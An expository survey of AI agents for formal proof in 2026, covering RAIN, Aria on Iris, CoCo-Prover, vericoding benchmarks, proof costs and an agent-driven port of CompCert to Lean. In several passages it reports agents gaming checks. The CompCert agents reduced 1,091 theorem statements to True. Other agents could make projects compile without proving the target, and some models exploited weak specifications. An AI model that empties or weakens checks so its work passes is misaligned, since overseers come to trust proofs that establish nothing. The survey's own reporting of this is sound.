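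Fixed rules can't repair a proof whose plan is wrong, such as one that does induction on the wrong variable. By 2026, coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex could search a codebase, edit files, run a compiler and respond to its errors, and proof repair needs the same skills. *RAIN* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a proof agent for Rocq along these lines. The paper's special contribution is in the information the model receives.

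### RAIN

Before the model starts, RAIN checks that the project compiles and builds an index of its definitions and the statements of its lemmas. The model then works in a loop of four actions:

- **Search** the project for names, lemmas or similar proofs.
- **Read** the statements and source code that look useful.
- **Edit** the proof, anywhere from a single step to a complete rewrite.
- **Get feedback** by running Rocq, and decide whether to search further, repair a step or change the plan.

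PALM selects lemmas once, before the model writes anything, so if it misses the decisive one, the model never receives it. In RAIN, the model can search for a lemma after an error shows that the proof needs one.

A language model that runs Rocq from the command line gets less feedback than a human user. For example, when a step fails to rewrite the goal with a hypothesis, Rocq reports that it found no matching expression but doesn't show the goal or the hypotheses. The model has to guess whether it rewrote in the wrong direction, picked the wrong hypothesis or made a mistake several steps earlier. RAIN finds the failing step, inserts a query just before it in a temporary version of the file, and runs Rocq again. It then returns the goals and hypotheses along with the error.

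Rocq also stops at its first error. If a proof has four cases and three contain mistakes, an ordinary agent needs a round of editing and checking to uncover each one. RAIN temporarily marks the failing case as admitted, Rocq's equivalent of "sorry", so that Rocq continues to the next error. It collects up to two more errors this way. If several cases fail in the same way, that suggests the problem was split badly, and the model can try a different split. Skipping a case can also cause spurious errors later in the proof, so RAIN stops collecting when the messages typical of such errors appear.

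At the end, RAIN accepts a proof only if Rocq accepts it, the theorem statement is unchanged, and the agent has added no new axioms or commands that skip a proof. RAIN checks all three because an agent can get a project to compile without proving the theorem it was given.

Zhou and colleagues compared RAIN with two older Rocq provers, Cobblestone and PALM, giving all three the same inexpensive model, DeepSeek-v4-flash. On PnVRocqLib, a Rocq library, RAIN proved 68 of 71 theorems (95.8%), while Cobblestone proved 38 with three times as long for each theorem. On a random sample of 93 theorems from CoqStoq, a benchmark drawn from open-source projects, RAIN proved 84 (90.3%) in one try each, and PALM proved 61 (65.6%) in up to 40 tries each. PALM scored 40.4% in 2024. That was on a different benchmark and with fewer tries, but a better model probably accounts for part of the progress.

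The comparison with general coding agents supports this. Zhou and colleagues ran each agent ten times on 100 CoqStoq theorems:

| Model | Agent | Theorems proved in at least one of ten tries | Tries that succeeded | Average cost per try |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | RAIN | 94% | 89.8% | $0.014 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | Claude Code | 93% | 85.7% | $0.028 |
| GPT-5.4 | RAIN | 95% | 92.7% | $0.515 |
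| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 96% | 94.7% | $0.622 |

The cost comparisons cover only theorems that both agents in a pair proved at least once. RAIN cost 49% less than Claude Code and 17% less than Codex, and it proved about as many theorems as either. So the special feedback made proofs cheaper but did not help RAIN prove many more theorems. Switching off both kinds of feedback lowered RAIN's success rate per try from 90.9% to 86.8%, and the full version cost about a quarter less than the version without feedback. The choice of model mattered much more. GPT-5.4 cost about 36 times as much per try as DeepSeek-v4-flash, and its success rate was a few percentage points higher. With a weaker model, Qwen3.5-Flash, RAIN succeeded on 36.7% of tries and Claude Code on 24.2%.

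The models may have seen the CoqStoq projects during training. To check for this, Zhou and colleagues took 100 theorems from Parcas, a Rocq project first uploaded in May 2026, a month after the release of DeepSeek-v4-flash. RAIN proved 98 of them in at least one of ten tries, so memorised proofs probably don't explain its results.

Long proofs are a more serious problem. Of the 100 CoqStoq theorems, 89 have human proofs of at most 30 steps. RAIN succeeded on 95.7% of its tries at those and 51.8% of its tries at the 11 with longer proofs. If each of the 11 had a 51.8% chance per try, ten tries would almost certainly prove them all, yet RAIN proved only nine. So it proves some long theorems almost routinely and can't prove others. Token use was also uneven. The median theorem took about 400,000 tokens and the mean was 3 million, so a few hard theorems used most of the computing. Zhou and colleagues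 note that Stepwise, a 2026 prover that searches tactic by tactic, proved 77% of its seL4 theorems overall but only about 20% of those with human proofs longer than ten lines.

A success rate of over 90% also overstates how much of a verification project an agent can do. For each benchmark theorem, Zhou and colleagues removed one proof from a finished project and left everything else, including the definitions, the exact statement and the lemmas people had devised to prove it. At 1.4 cents a try, an agent could make one attempt at each of seL4's 100,000 lemmas for about $1,400, if they were as easy as the CoqStoq sample. But in its largest proof step, the seL4 team spent most of its effort on invariants, which it had to discover before it could prove them. Tan's Dalek-Bench, built from a project to verify a widely used cryptography library, tests Lean agents at the scale of a whole repository,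 and the agents did poorly in his first results.

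## How much proof work on real software can AI do now, and at what price?

RAIN restored about 90% of the proofs its testers had removed from finished Rocq projects. In July 2026 another team reported that an agent had restored every proof in a much harder library. In both studies only the proofs were missing, and agents do much worse when they also have to find the lemmas. The price of a proof varies severalfold depending on the model and the software around it.

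### Every lemma in Iris

The harder library is Iris, which is used in Rocq to prove properties of programs whose threads share memory. It builds on separation logic, which lets a proof about one region of memory ignore the others. Threads can interleave their steps in many orders, and an Iris proof has to cover all of them. Researchers have used Iris to verify parts of Rust's standard library, file systems and hypervisors. Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) say in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* that proving a single non-trivial lemma can take an expert hours or even days.

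Their system, Aria, runs Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 inside a harness, an ordinary program that starts the agent and checks its work. They took every lemma in Iris's four core modules whose original proof ended in "Qed", the command that closes an ordinary Rocq proof. For each one, they deleted the human proof, kept the statement, and gave the agent the lemma's name with an instruction to prove it. The agent read the file and wrote a proof, which the harness checked with Rocq. If Rocq rejected the proof, the harness returned the error and the open goal, as RAIN does, and the agent could retry up to 30 times in the same conversation.

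The harness has no method of its own for choosing lemmas or splitting goals. Like RAIN, it rejects proofs that skip a step, add an axiom or alter the target lemma. It also stops any tactic that runs for more than 300 seconds, since some tactics never finish. The agent had no network access or version history, so it could not look up the deleted proofs.

| Library | Lemmas proved | Proved at the first attempt | Most retries for one lemma |
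| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iris core (Rocq) | 4,257 of 4,257 | 79.2% | 28 |
| RustBelt, safety proofs for Rust's standard library (Rocq) | 217 of 217 | 73% | 13 |
| reglang, the theory of regular expressions (Rocq) | 318 of 318 | 75.5% | 6 |
| iris-lean, three files not yet translated from Rocq (Lean) | 72 of 72 | 90.3% | 1 |

The Iris run took about 380 hours of model time, or 16 days, without human intervention. Each lemma took 321 seconds on average, and the longest took 4.7 hours. RustBelt's lemmas took longer, 706 seconds on average, because their proofs are longer. On reglang, earlier language-model provers could prove barely one lemma in eight.

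The Lean files also let Kan and colleagues compare two divisions of the same mathematics, which the Rocq originals state in 49 lemmas and the Lean version in 72 smaller ones. Aria's first-attempt success rate was 75.5% on the larger lemmas and 90.3% on the smaller ones, and its mean time per lemma fell from 149 to 97 seconds. Kan and colleagues conclude that smaller lemmas are easier to prove. But multiplying the mean times by the number of lemmas gives a total of about 2.0 hours for the 49 and 1.9 hours for the 72, so the splitting, which a person did, saved almost no time overall.

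### How far the Iris result carries

Iris dates from 2015, and experts have refined it for more than a decade. Much of that work was finding definitions and lemmas that make the later proofs possible. Aria built on all of it, and nobody would have that help at the start of a new project. The agent could see from a lemma's statement which fact the library needed next, and could often prove it using the lemmas before it. Kan and colleagues found in the logs that the agent usually began by looking for a similar lemma and adapting its proof.

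The deleted proofs had also been public for years, so Opus 4.7 may have seen them in training. Kan and colleagues reply that, apart from trivial one-line cases, Aria's proofs differ from the originals. That is good evidence against copying but weaker evidence that the model had never learned the arguments. The team included the Lean files partly to settle this, because nobody had proved those 72 lemmas in Lean, but a model could have translated the public Rocq proofs of the same mathematics from memory. The retries are better evidence, because Aria failed on 884 of the Iris lemmas at first and proved all of them after reading Rocq's error messages, which recall alone can't explain.

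Kan and colleagues conclude that the search procedures and lemma selectors of earlier provers are unnecessary, but their experiments can't separate the effect of removing these components from the effect of using a newer model. They compare Aria with published scores of 12% to 48%, which older systems achieved with older models. To separate the two effects, someone would have to run Opus 4.7 inside one of the older systems.

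The experiments also leave the price unknown, because the team ran Aria on a flat-rate Claude subscription instead of paying for each token.

### The seL4 proofs

Published scores on seL4 are much lower. In February 2026, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested a prover on 660 theorems from the parts of the Isabelle proof that the seL4 project marks as important, and it proved 51.67% of them (*Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*). The best earlier result was 27.06%, by GPT-4 on a different selection of 340 theorems, so the two scores are only roughly comparable.

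With 7 billion parameters, their prover, AutoReal-Prover, is small enough to run on a company's own machines. Zhang and colleagues trained it on about 200,000 individual steps from existing seL4 proofs, which a language model had annotated with explanations of how each step changed the proof state. The prover writes a whole proof at once without using Isabelle along the way. They kept the 660 test theorems out of the training data, but the training steps came from the same project, so the prover had learned that project's proof style. It also proved 53.88% of 451 theorems from three security projects outside seL4, so at least some of what it learned carries over.

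The prover also received part of the answer. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, it had to prove a theorem about capabilities, the access tokens that seL4 uses. Along with the statement, it received the definition of the function involved and a lemma about going through a list, and its proof used both. In a real project, a person or program would have had to find that lemma first.

PROMISE, which Ahn and colleagues published in April 2026, does that search by looking for old proofs in which the goals and assumptions changed in a similar way from step to step. It then gives fragments of those proofs to the model. Searching for similar wording misses such proofs when they concern different data structures. Ahn and colleagues report that PROMISE beat two earlier systems by up to 26 percentage points, or 186% in relative terms, which implies a rise from about 14% to about 40%.

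These scores are a poor guide to what the best models could do on seL4, because AutoReal-Prover started from a small model of an earlier generation and PROMISE's models included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1. Stepwise has reached 77%, though on its own selection of seL4 theorems. An Aria-style run on seL4 would be a fairer test, but neither seL4 team tried one.

### When the lemmas are missing

In *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (October 2026), Yao, Holzer and colleagues tested agents on Vero, a benchmark that Lean users built from whole code repositories. Its tasks supply the programs and specifications, and the agent has to write the proofs. A single task can contain dozens of proof obligations that depend on each other, and one task has 56.

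Ordinary coding agents did badly on the 43 tasks. Codex with GPT-5.6-Terra finished one, Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.5 Flash finished three, and DeepSeek's agent with DeepSeek-V4-Flash finished none. The same agents did well on standalone proof obligations. Codex, for example, proved 85.3% of 300 obligations generated from programs in C and the verification language Why3.

This is partly because one unproved obligation fails the whole task. Obligations in the same repository also often need the same missing fact, and an agent that works through them one by one either proves that fact again or gets stuck on it each time.

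CoCo-Prover, the system that Yao and colleagues built, records which obligations depend on which lemmas. At each step one model, the router, picks a group of similar goals and chooses one of four actions:

- Run Lean's automatic tactics, without calling a model at all.
- Have a model write the proof, within a set budget.
- Have a model propose a helper lemma that several goals could share.
- Have a model review a failed attempt, and go back to the last point that the failure didn't affect.

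A false helper lemma can waste work, because the system may build other proofs on it before Lean rejects it. CoCo-Prover therefore first tests a proposed lemma on random values. If none of them disproves it, a model suggests awkward cases, such as an index at the edge of an array, and the system tests those.

CoCo-Prover finished 26 of the 43 Vero tasks with Gemini 3.5 Flash, 23 with GPT-5.6-Terra, and 6 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On 30 smaller problems, removing the action that proposes lemmas raised the total cost by 41.6% and lost three of the 30 proofs. Replacing the router with a fixed order of actions raised the cost by 39.9% and lost one proof.

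This seems to contradict Kan and colleagues, who found that a capable agent needs no such apparatus, but the two teams tested different kinds of work. Each Iris lemma came with its supporting lemmas already in place, while in a Vero task the agent has to organise its own. On small single-function problems, where there is little to organise, CoCo-Prover's advantage over the best competing agent almost disappears with a strong model. The Aria team did not try Opus 4.7 on repository tasks, and it might complete more of them unaided than GPT-5.6-Terra did.

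### Writing the program and the proof together

Vericoding benchmarks supply only the specification, and the model writes both the program and its proof. The largest has more than 12,000 tasks in Dafny, Verus and Lean. When that benchmark appeared, Lean was the hardest of the three languages, with a pass rate of 27%.

In an MIT master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026; not the Yao behind CoCo-Prover) reran 423 of the Lean tasks with newer models. The first run kept the benchmark's original method. A model got five attempts with its reasoning mode off, and each attempt was a fresh conversation containing only the last failure and Lean's errors. GPT-5.4 solved 24.6% of the tasks, barely more than the 22.5% GPT-5 solved in the original study. Three cheaper models solved none.

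Yao then changed how the models worked, which helped far more than the new model had. They could now reason before answering, keep one conversation going and search Mathlib for lemmas. GPT-5.4 solved 60.3% of tasks with ten model calls per task and 95.0% with 50.

The 62 tasks about arithmetic on very large numbers, which cryptography depends on, were the hardest. GPT-5.4 had solved 20 of them after 20 calls, 42 after 30 calls and 54 after 50 calls, so a limit of 20 calls would have made most of them look out of reach. GPT-5.4-mini, a weaker model, gained much less from extra calls. It had solved eight tasks after ten calls and 11 after 50, though it used more tokens per task than GPT-5.4.

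Yao also tried a more elaborate design, in which a parent model had several subagents pursue different proof approaches and built on their partial results. With the same 50 calls, this design solved 67.8% of tasks, while the plain agent solved 95.0%. A revised version that resumed whole conversations solved some tasks of medium difficulty with fewer tokens, but the plain agent still did better on the hardest tasks.

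A 95% score needs some care to interpret, because a model that writes the program can choose a slow, simple one whose proof is easy, as long as the specification doesn't mention speed. Models can also exploit weak specifications, as Tan's Dafny models did during training. Yao left out the parts of the benchmark whose specifications came from loose English or Python, but a language model had translated two of the remaining three sets into Lean from other verification languages. The tasks are also small. CoCo-Prover with GPT-5.6-Terra proved all 189 problems in Verina, one of these sets, when it was given the programs, and GPT-5.4 solved 96.3% of them when it had to write the programs. The comparison is loose because the models and budgets differed, but writing the program seems to add little difficulty at this size.

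### What a proof costs

None of these studies reports a price per proof. The figures below are calculated from the totals in two of them.

Yao's ten-call run with GPT-5.4 cost $65.06 and solved 255 tasks, or 26 cents per solved task, including the money spent on failures. For the 50-call run, Yao reports only tokens, about twice as many per task as in the ten-call run. At the same price per token, the 50-call run would have cost about $130 for 402 solved tasks, or 32 cents each. The 147 additional solved tasks would have cost about 44 cents each. These costs are all underestimates because Yao counted the rereading of earlier conversation as free. Providers charge roughly a tenth of the normal price for it, which Yao estimates adds about half to the input bill of a ten-call conversation.

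CoCo-Prover's costs include rereading but not failed attempts. The table covers its three sets of single-function problems, 427 in all. The Gemini and GPT prices date from July 2026 and the DeepSeek prices from August.

| Model | Price per million tokens, input / output | Problems proved | Average cost per proof |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | $2.50 / $15.00 | 419 | $1.00 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $1.50 / $9.00 | 409 | $2.30 |
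| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | $0.44 / $1.32 | 417 | $0.40 |

A model's price per token is a poor guide to what its proofs cost. Gemini 3.5 Flash costs 40% less per token than GPT-5.6-Terra, but its proofs cost more than twice as much. Output from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open-weight model, costs about an eleventh as much as output from GPT-5.6-Terra, but its proofs still cost 40% as much. Yao and colleagues note that DeepSeek-V4-Flash tends to produce very long reasoning. They calculated its costs at DeepSeek's peak-hour rate, which is twice the rate at other times.

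The software around the model matters about as much as the choice between these models. One problem asks for a function that joins the numbers from 0 to n with spaces, and its specification splits the result at the spaces and checks each piece. The program is one line, but CoCo-Prover needed 191 lines to prove it correct, because Lean's library had no theorem that splitting undoes joining for its text type. That proof cost $2.36. Codex, with the same model, found a 149-line proof for $8.67, of which $6.67 went on rereading its growing conversation. A third agent spent $5.48 and failed.

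Costs also vary between identical runs. When Yao and colleagues ran CoCo-Prover three times on the same ten algorithm problems with GPT-5.6-Terra, the standard deviation of the cost was a third of the mean. The smallest saving over the strongest competing prover, 1.3%, could therefore easily be noise, and the largest, 30.9%, is more informative.

Open-weight models compare well with closed ones on short proofs but badly on long ones. Kan and colleagues ran Aria on 40 Iris lemmas with Opus 4.7 and with Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model. Both proved all 40, but Kimi took about seven times as long and needed up to 24 retries for a lemma, against at most three for Opus. Another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, also proved all 40 but used two to three times as many tokens as Kimi. Across the wider library, Kimi often failed on proofs longer than about 50 lines even after 30 retries, while Opus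 wrote proofs of more than 200 lines. The pattern is the same on Vero, where DeepSeek-V4-Flash nearly matched GPT-5.6-Terra on the single-function problems but finished about a quarter as many repository tasks.

People wrote the seL4 proofs, and at $362 per line of code the work cost about $3.1 million, or $16 for each of the 200,000 lines of proof. Finding the proofs took 11 of the 20 person-years, or about $9 a line. On the number-joining problem, CoCo-Prover cost about 1.2 cents per line of proof and Codex about 5.8 cents. By this count the AI tools were between 150 and 700 times cheaper, but the ratio is based on a single small problem, and agents may write longer proofs than people do.

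A second, equally rough estimate comes from the Iris library. At 26 cents to $2.30 per proof, its 4,257 lemmas would cost between $1,100 and $9,800, assuming Opus 4.7 cost about as much to run on them as the cheaper models did on their own tasks. Many of the lemmas are trivial and some take days, so suppose an expert averaged half an hour on each. The work would take the expert a little over a person-year, or about $150,000 at seL4's rates. AI would then make writing the proofs between 15 and 140 times cheaper. The seL4 figures also include the search for invariants, which was not part of the Iris run.

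## Can agents build, port and maintain whole verified systems?

In most of the experiments so far, people had already built the verified system, and the agent only had to restore a piece that the testers had removed. Building and maintaining a whole system also involves settling the definitions that thousands of proofs will share, dividing the proofs among many workers, and repairing them when the program changes. In 2026 several teams gave agents this work too. The best documented case is a port of CompCert, the verified C compiler, from Rocq to Lean.

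### Porting a compiler in six weeks

Lean can't load Rocq's proofs. The two proof assistants differ in their libraries, their tactics and some details of their logic, so a port means rewriting every definition, theorem and proof. Wang and colleagues did this between 11 August and 24 September 2026. One of them directed parallel coding agents, which ran in Codex on GPT-5.6 Sol and, from 17 September, on GPT-6 Astra.

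The Rocq modules the agents ported have 149,038 lines. The Lean version has 391,963, counting comments and blank lines. It covers every step from a parsed C program to assembly code for 64-bit PC processors. The agents proved all 4,908 obligations on the project's list, which leaves out many supporting lemmas.

Agents get the most done when many run at once, but the parts of a compiler proof depend on each other. If one agent gets a shared definition wrong, others build on the error, and the kernel still accepts their proofs. Wang and colleagues therefore had the agents translate and check the definitions and theorem statements before proving most of the theorems.

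| Stage | Work | Dates (2026) | Recorded tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Fix which parts of CompCert to port and what the port must prove | 11–17 August | 0.3 billion (0.4%) |
| 2 | Try out solutions to problems that could upset later work | 11–16 August | 8.8 billion (11%) |
| 3 | Translate definitions and theorem statements, in 166 units | 17–20 August | 2.2 billion (3%) |
| 4 | Compare the translations with the Rocq source and repair them | 20 August–2 September | 49.0 billion (59%) |
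| 5 | Reconstruct the proofs in parallel | 2–21 September | 22.1 billion (27%) |
| 6 | Finish the hardest proofs in sessions guided by the expert | 21–22 September | 0.7 billion (1%) |
| 7 | Connect the verified core to a working compiler, test it and speed it up | 22–24 September | 0.4 billion (0.5%) |

Infinite executions were one of the problems in the second stage. A C program can run forever while producing output, and CompCert represents that endless output as an infinite data structure. Rocq allows such structures, but the version of Lean that the team used does not. The agents replaced the structure with a function that takes a position and returns the output event at that position. Before any other agent relied on the new representation, they proved that CompCert's arguments about endless programs still worked with it.

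Floating-point arithmetic took far more effort, about 108 agent-hours. Lean's mathematical model of floating-point numbers treats all "not a number" (NaN) values as one value. CompCert keeps their exact bits, because a C program can store a NaN in memory and read its bits.

### The audit that found 1,091 empty theorems

The first audit in stage 4 found 1,091 statements that the agents had reduced to True, a proposition that always holds and can be proved in one step. The kernel would have accepted all 1,091 proofs, but they would have established nothing about the compiler. The project's build had given no warning because its main file imported none of the translated modules, so the build compiled only that file.

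Later rounds found subtler mistakes. CompCert defines list membership by two rules: an element is in the list if it equals the first item, or if it is in the rest. An agent had replaced the rules with the single statement that some item in the list equals the element. The two definitions are logically equivalent, but later proofs did induction on the two rules, which the replacement would have made impossible.

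Over the audit's eleven broad rounds, the number of units with a critical finding peaked at 104 and then fell to one. Wang and colleagues note that the last mistake with wide consequences turned up in the third round, so they could probably have stopped earlier and spent less, though they had no way of knowing that then. A second port of this kind would therefore need less than the 59%.

Even so, the audit was incomplete. In the final check of the list of obligations, 25 units had no accepted result, and the expert waived two planned final reviews. The agents later found two more mistakes while writing proofs. In one, converting 1.0 from single to double precision and then to an integer gave 0. In the other, a theorem was missing two of its assumptions. In both cases the agents proved in Lean that the translated statement was false, which justified changing it.

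Proof attempts can expose a false statement in this way, but not one that is true and merely weaker than the original, so the team also compared the two compilers directly. For 18,807 test programs at the higher optimisation setting, the intermediate code was identical after each of the nine stages they compared. This is strong evidence that the agents translated those parts of the compiler correctly, but much weaker evidence about the mathematical definition of C on which the theorem rests. Wang and colleagues point out that mistakenly treating too many C programs as undefined would weaken the theorem without changing any test result.

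### Reconstructing the proofs

An agent usually took up to four related obligations from one file. Larger batches risked filling the model's context window before the agent finished, and smaller ones made agents reread the same files. Of the 4,908 obligations, 170 were already complete when this stage began. The automatic run proved another 4,267, about 90% of the rest, before the expert stopped it with 471 left. Many of the 471 were basic facts, including 161 about the integers.

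For those, the expert opened sessions on single files, allowed longer timeouts and told the agents to finish. The agents supplied the proof strategies and the missing lemmas.

Wang and colleagues classified all 1,071 substantive messages that people sent during the project. Of these, 951 organised the work, 117 reviewed or discussed technical matters, and three gave technical direction. In one of the three, the expert tentatively suggested filling the empty statements with "sorry". The agent replied that a worker can postpone a proof but has to reconstruct the exact statement first. The other two concerned the register allocator, and the expert overruled an agent's recommendation only once.

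The count of three probably understates how much the project needed the expert. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that message counts don't measure the time a person spends reading or thinking. Their rules also classify scheduling a review or moving to the next stage as workflow, although judging when the definitions are good enough to build on takes someone who understands verified compilers.

### What the port cost

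Wang and colleagues recorded a total of 83.5 billion tokens but do not report what they cost. Of the input tokens, 94% were cached, meaning that the model had already processed the text and the provider charges a tenth of the normal rate for it.

The estimate below is calculated from list prices. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* page lists $4 per million input tokens, $0.40 per million cached input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Until 21 August the prices were $5, $0.50 and $30, according to the forum post *Sol now costs over 20% less*. OpenAI charges $10, $1 and $50 for GPT-6 Astra. The agents switched models during stage 5, so the cost of that stage lies between a lower and an upper bound.

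| Stages | Price used | Estimated cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–3 | GPT-5.6 Sol, before the price cut | $7,800 |
| 4 (audit and repair) | GPT-5.6 Sol, after the price cut | $34,500 |
| 5 (proof reconstruction) | All Sol, or all Astra | $16,400 to $41,000 |
| 6–7 | GPT-6 Astra | $2,000 |
| Total | | about $61,000 to $85,000 |

Astra ran for about five of the twenty days in stage 5, so the true cost is probably nearer the lower end. But about a quarter of the sessions left no record of their token use. If those sessions used as many tokens on average as the others, they would add roughly a third to the bill. OpenAI also adds surcharges for storing text in the cache and for very long prompts, and the records don't show how often these applied.

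The total is 41 to 57 cents per line of the original Rocq. The last two proof-writing stages, 5 and 6, cost about $4 to $9 for each obligation still open when they began, several times the cost of most of CoCo-Prover's single-function problems. At seL4's rate of about $157,000 per person-year, six weeks of the expert's time adds about $18,000. At the same rate, the three person-years spent on the first version of CompCert would cost about $470,000, and that version was less than a third the size of the development that Wang and colleagues ported.

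That comparison overstates the agents' achievement, because Leroy had to invent what they translated. CompCert's designers had already chosen the chain of intermediate languages, the memory model, the theorem for each step and its proof. A port therefore avoids nearly all of the search for invariants that took up most of the effort in the seL4 proof. CompCert is also public, mature and well documented, so it was probably in the models' training data.

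Porting is still slow for people. Wang and colleagues point out that contributors moving the Iris library from Rocq to Lean have needed several years, and agents joined that effort only late.

In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler*, Paraskevopoulou describes using Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, to prove part of CertiRocq, a verified compiler for programs written in Rocq. Experts had spent several months proving one of the compiler's transformations correct. Paraskevopoulou asked the agent to adapt their technique to a related transformation, which gives a name to every intermediate result. A person guided the work but wrote none of the proof, and the commits span about 96 hours. Again, the agent had a finished proof as its model, but the agent could not simply translate that proof because the two transformations differ.

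### Adding optimisations to the ported compiler

Wang and colleagues also tested whether agents could develop the compiler further. They gave GPT-6 Astra 24 hours of working time to make compiled programs run faster without weakening the correctness theorem, once in Lean and once in the original Rocq.

Astra added three new optimisations in Lean and proved each one correct, with no human input after the initial instructions. Two of them copy code. Path splitting makes separate copies of the code that follows a branch, so later optimisations can use facts specific to each path. Loop unrolling copies a loop's body, so several passes through the loop become one longer pass. Astra wrote one proof for both, which shows that copying preserves the program's meaning whichever copies run.

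The third optimisation reorders neighbouring instructions that don't depend on each other. Halfway through a reordered pair, the old program and the new one have executed different instructions, so their states don't match. Astra's proof tracks this partial progress until both instructions have run and the states agree again. The seL4 team had to make similar arguments for operations that briefly break an invariant.

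| | Lean | Rocq |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Less running time than with original CompCert, 29 small programs | 11.7% | 2.3% |
| Less running time than with original CompCert, ten inputs from the SPEC benchmarks | 6.9% | 2.2% |
| New verified optimisations | 3 | 0 |
| Lines added or deleted | 2,833 | 252 |
| Variants that passed a full build with proofs | 106 | 40 |

The gap between the columns exists partly because the campaigns started from different points. Across all 39 workloads, code from the Lean compiler already ran 1.8% faster than code from the original compiler when Astra began. Astra's changes then saved 8.9% in Lean, against 2.3% in Rocq. The agent tuned its changes on the programs used to measure them, and Wang and colleagues make no claim about other programs. They ran one campaign per model in each proof assistant, which is too few to tell whether Lean suits the model better or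 one search was luckier. Two cheaper models, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash and Kimi K3.1, added no verified optimisations in either proof assistant.

The Lean compiler also takes about twice as long as the original to compile a program. On the small programs, code compiled by GCC, the standard unverified compiler, ran in about 20% less time than code compiled by CompCert, and Astra closed a little over half of that gap in a day.

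The Lean campaign used 454 million tokens, which would have cost only about $800 at list price if the same share was cached as during the port.

Compilers suit this kind of work especially well because every optimisation has to satisfy the same theorem. Nobody had to write a new specification for any of the three, so H in the cost model was close to zero. H would be higher for an application whose new features each need their own specification.

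### Building something new

Unlike C compilers, which have CompCert, most software has no verified version for an agent to copy. Spiwack writes in *Are we formal proofs yet?* (2026) that formal proof was "at best an afterthought of the programming community" for half a century, so an agent verifying an ordinary program has to start with little more than a description of it.

Several reports on this question come from the people around F*, a programming language in which developers write code and proofs together. The F* team dates the change to late 2025, when, according to its *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming* page, models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, working inside coding tools, made it possible for agents to write hundreds of thousands of lines of programs and proofs.

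*Proofs Promptly* (Ioannidis, Swamy and colleagues, 2026) describes how experts worked with agents that could use a command line and a proof assistant. The agents built verified data structures for a standard library, translated unverified code into a formal language while working out its specification, and moved existing proofs to new frameworks. The experts described each problem in ordinary language, reviewed the specifications the agents had written and occasionally supplied a key invariant.

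Ioannidis and colleagues estimate that three experts did in two weeks what would have taken roughly half a year by hand. The saving is about fourfold if they mean half a year of one person's work (26 person-weeks against six), or thirteenfold if they mean half a year for all three. Both are well below most of the 15- to 140-fold range estimated for writing the Iris proofs, as one would expect when the estimate includes the experts' time and they still have to read specifications. The half-year figure is the team's own estimate, and nobody did the work by hand to check it.

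Agents have gone further, with less human writing, on textbook algorithms. Microsoft Research's *Formalizing Data Structures and Algorithms with Agents* (2026) describes how agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote more than 100,000 lines of specifications, code and proofs in a few weeks, covering around 50 data structures and algorithms from a standard textbook. The researcher in charge wrote none of those lines and only gave the agents instructions in ordinary language. An earlier project by the same researcher came to about 10,000 lines.

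That is about 2,000 lines per algorithm, and anyone who wants to trust the result has to read at least the specifications. Topos Institute's *APAS-VERUS* (2026) is a talk about implementing 121 variants of textbook algorithms and verifying them in Verus. The speaker says the bottleneck is now the time it takes to review the code and proofs. Of the variants, 81 are parallel, which makes them harder to verify. But textbook algorithms are easier than most software in one respect, because the textbook already describes what each one should do.

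Cryptography is similar, since its specifications come from published standards. Daniel Vaughan (2026) describes a project in SPARK, a version of the programming language Ada with its own automatic prover. Agents wrote 77,700 lines of verified code and discharged 49,280 proof obligations. The obligation count isn't comparable to CompCert's 4,908, because verifiers like SPARK automatically generate many small obligations, such as a check that an index stays within its array. The human supervisor gave strategic direction and reviewed the specifications against the standards, but wrote no code or proofs.

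Three defects remained despite the proofs. In FrodoKEM, a scheme for exchanging secret keys, the agent had fixed the encoding at two bits per number, which is correct in only some cases. The proofs succeeded because their specification allowed this.

The SPARK project switched from GPT-5.5 to Claude Opus 4.8 with little difference in quality, and Vaughan concludes that the verifier matters more than the model. The results for RAIN and CoCo-Prover cast doubt on this, because weaker models did far worse with the same feedback. Both models in the SPARK project were among the strongest of their time, so the switch is little evidence of how a cheaper one would have done.

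Don Syme's experiment relies least on people. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes a workflow from GitHub Next, GitHub's research group, in which agents study a codebase, write specifications for it and prove theorems in Lean with "near-zero human involvement". On three real codebases, the workflow produced more than 1,200 theorems, and it found real bugs in a drone autopilot.

The bugs are better evidence than the theorem count, because running the program can confirm a bug. A theorem is only as good as its statement, and here the agents chose the statements. The CompCert port had 1,091 empty statements before its first audit, even though its agents were copying from a correct source. Autopilots aren't written in Lean, so the theorems must be about a Lean model of the code, and somebody has to check that the model matches it. Lean Squad probably works best for finding bugs and drafting specifications,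 which is useful even if nobody relies on the theorems.

### Why small changes break proofs

A verified program stays verified only if someone maintains its proofs. Adding the new access token to seL4 was a small code change, but it took the team a person-year. Much smaller changes also break proofs, for a different reason.

Suppose a function returns the last digit of a number. A typical proof script replaces the function's name with its definition and then simplifies the result. If a programmer moves the function's body into a helper, as programmers often do to keep code tidy, the program behaves exactly as before and the theorem is still true. But the proof fails, because replacing the function's name now produces only a call to the helper. The script has no step that replaces the helper's name with its definition, so the simplification step has nothing to simplify.

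Proof scripts contain many references to the form of a program, such as the names of its definitions, the order of its branches and the exact shape of a goal, so edits to the program can break them. Automatic verifiers have a similar weakness even without scripts. According to 2026 slides from Lean, minor code edits broke the solver Z3's proofs when Lean's creator used it to verify whole programs, and he started Lean in 2013 to merge automatic and interactive proving.

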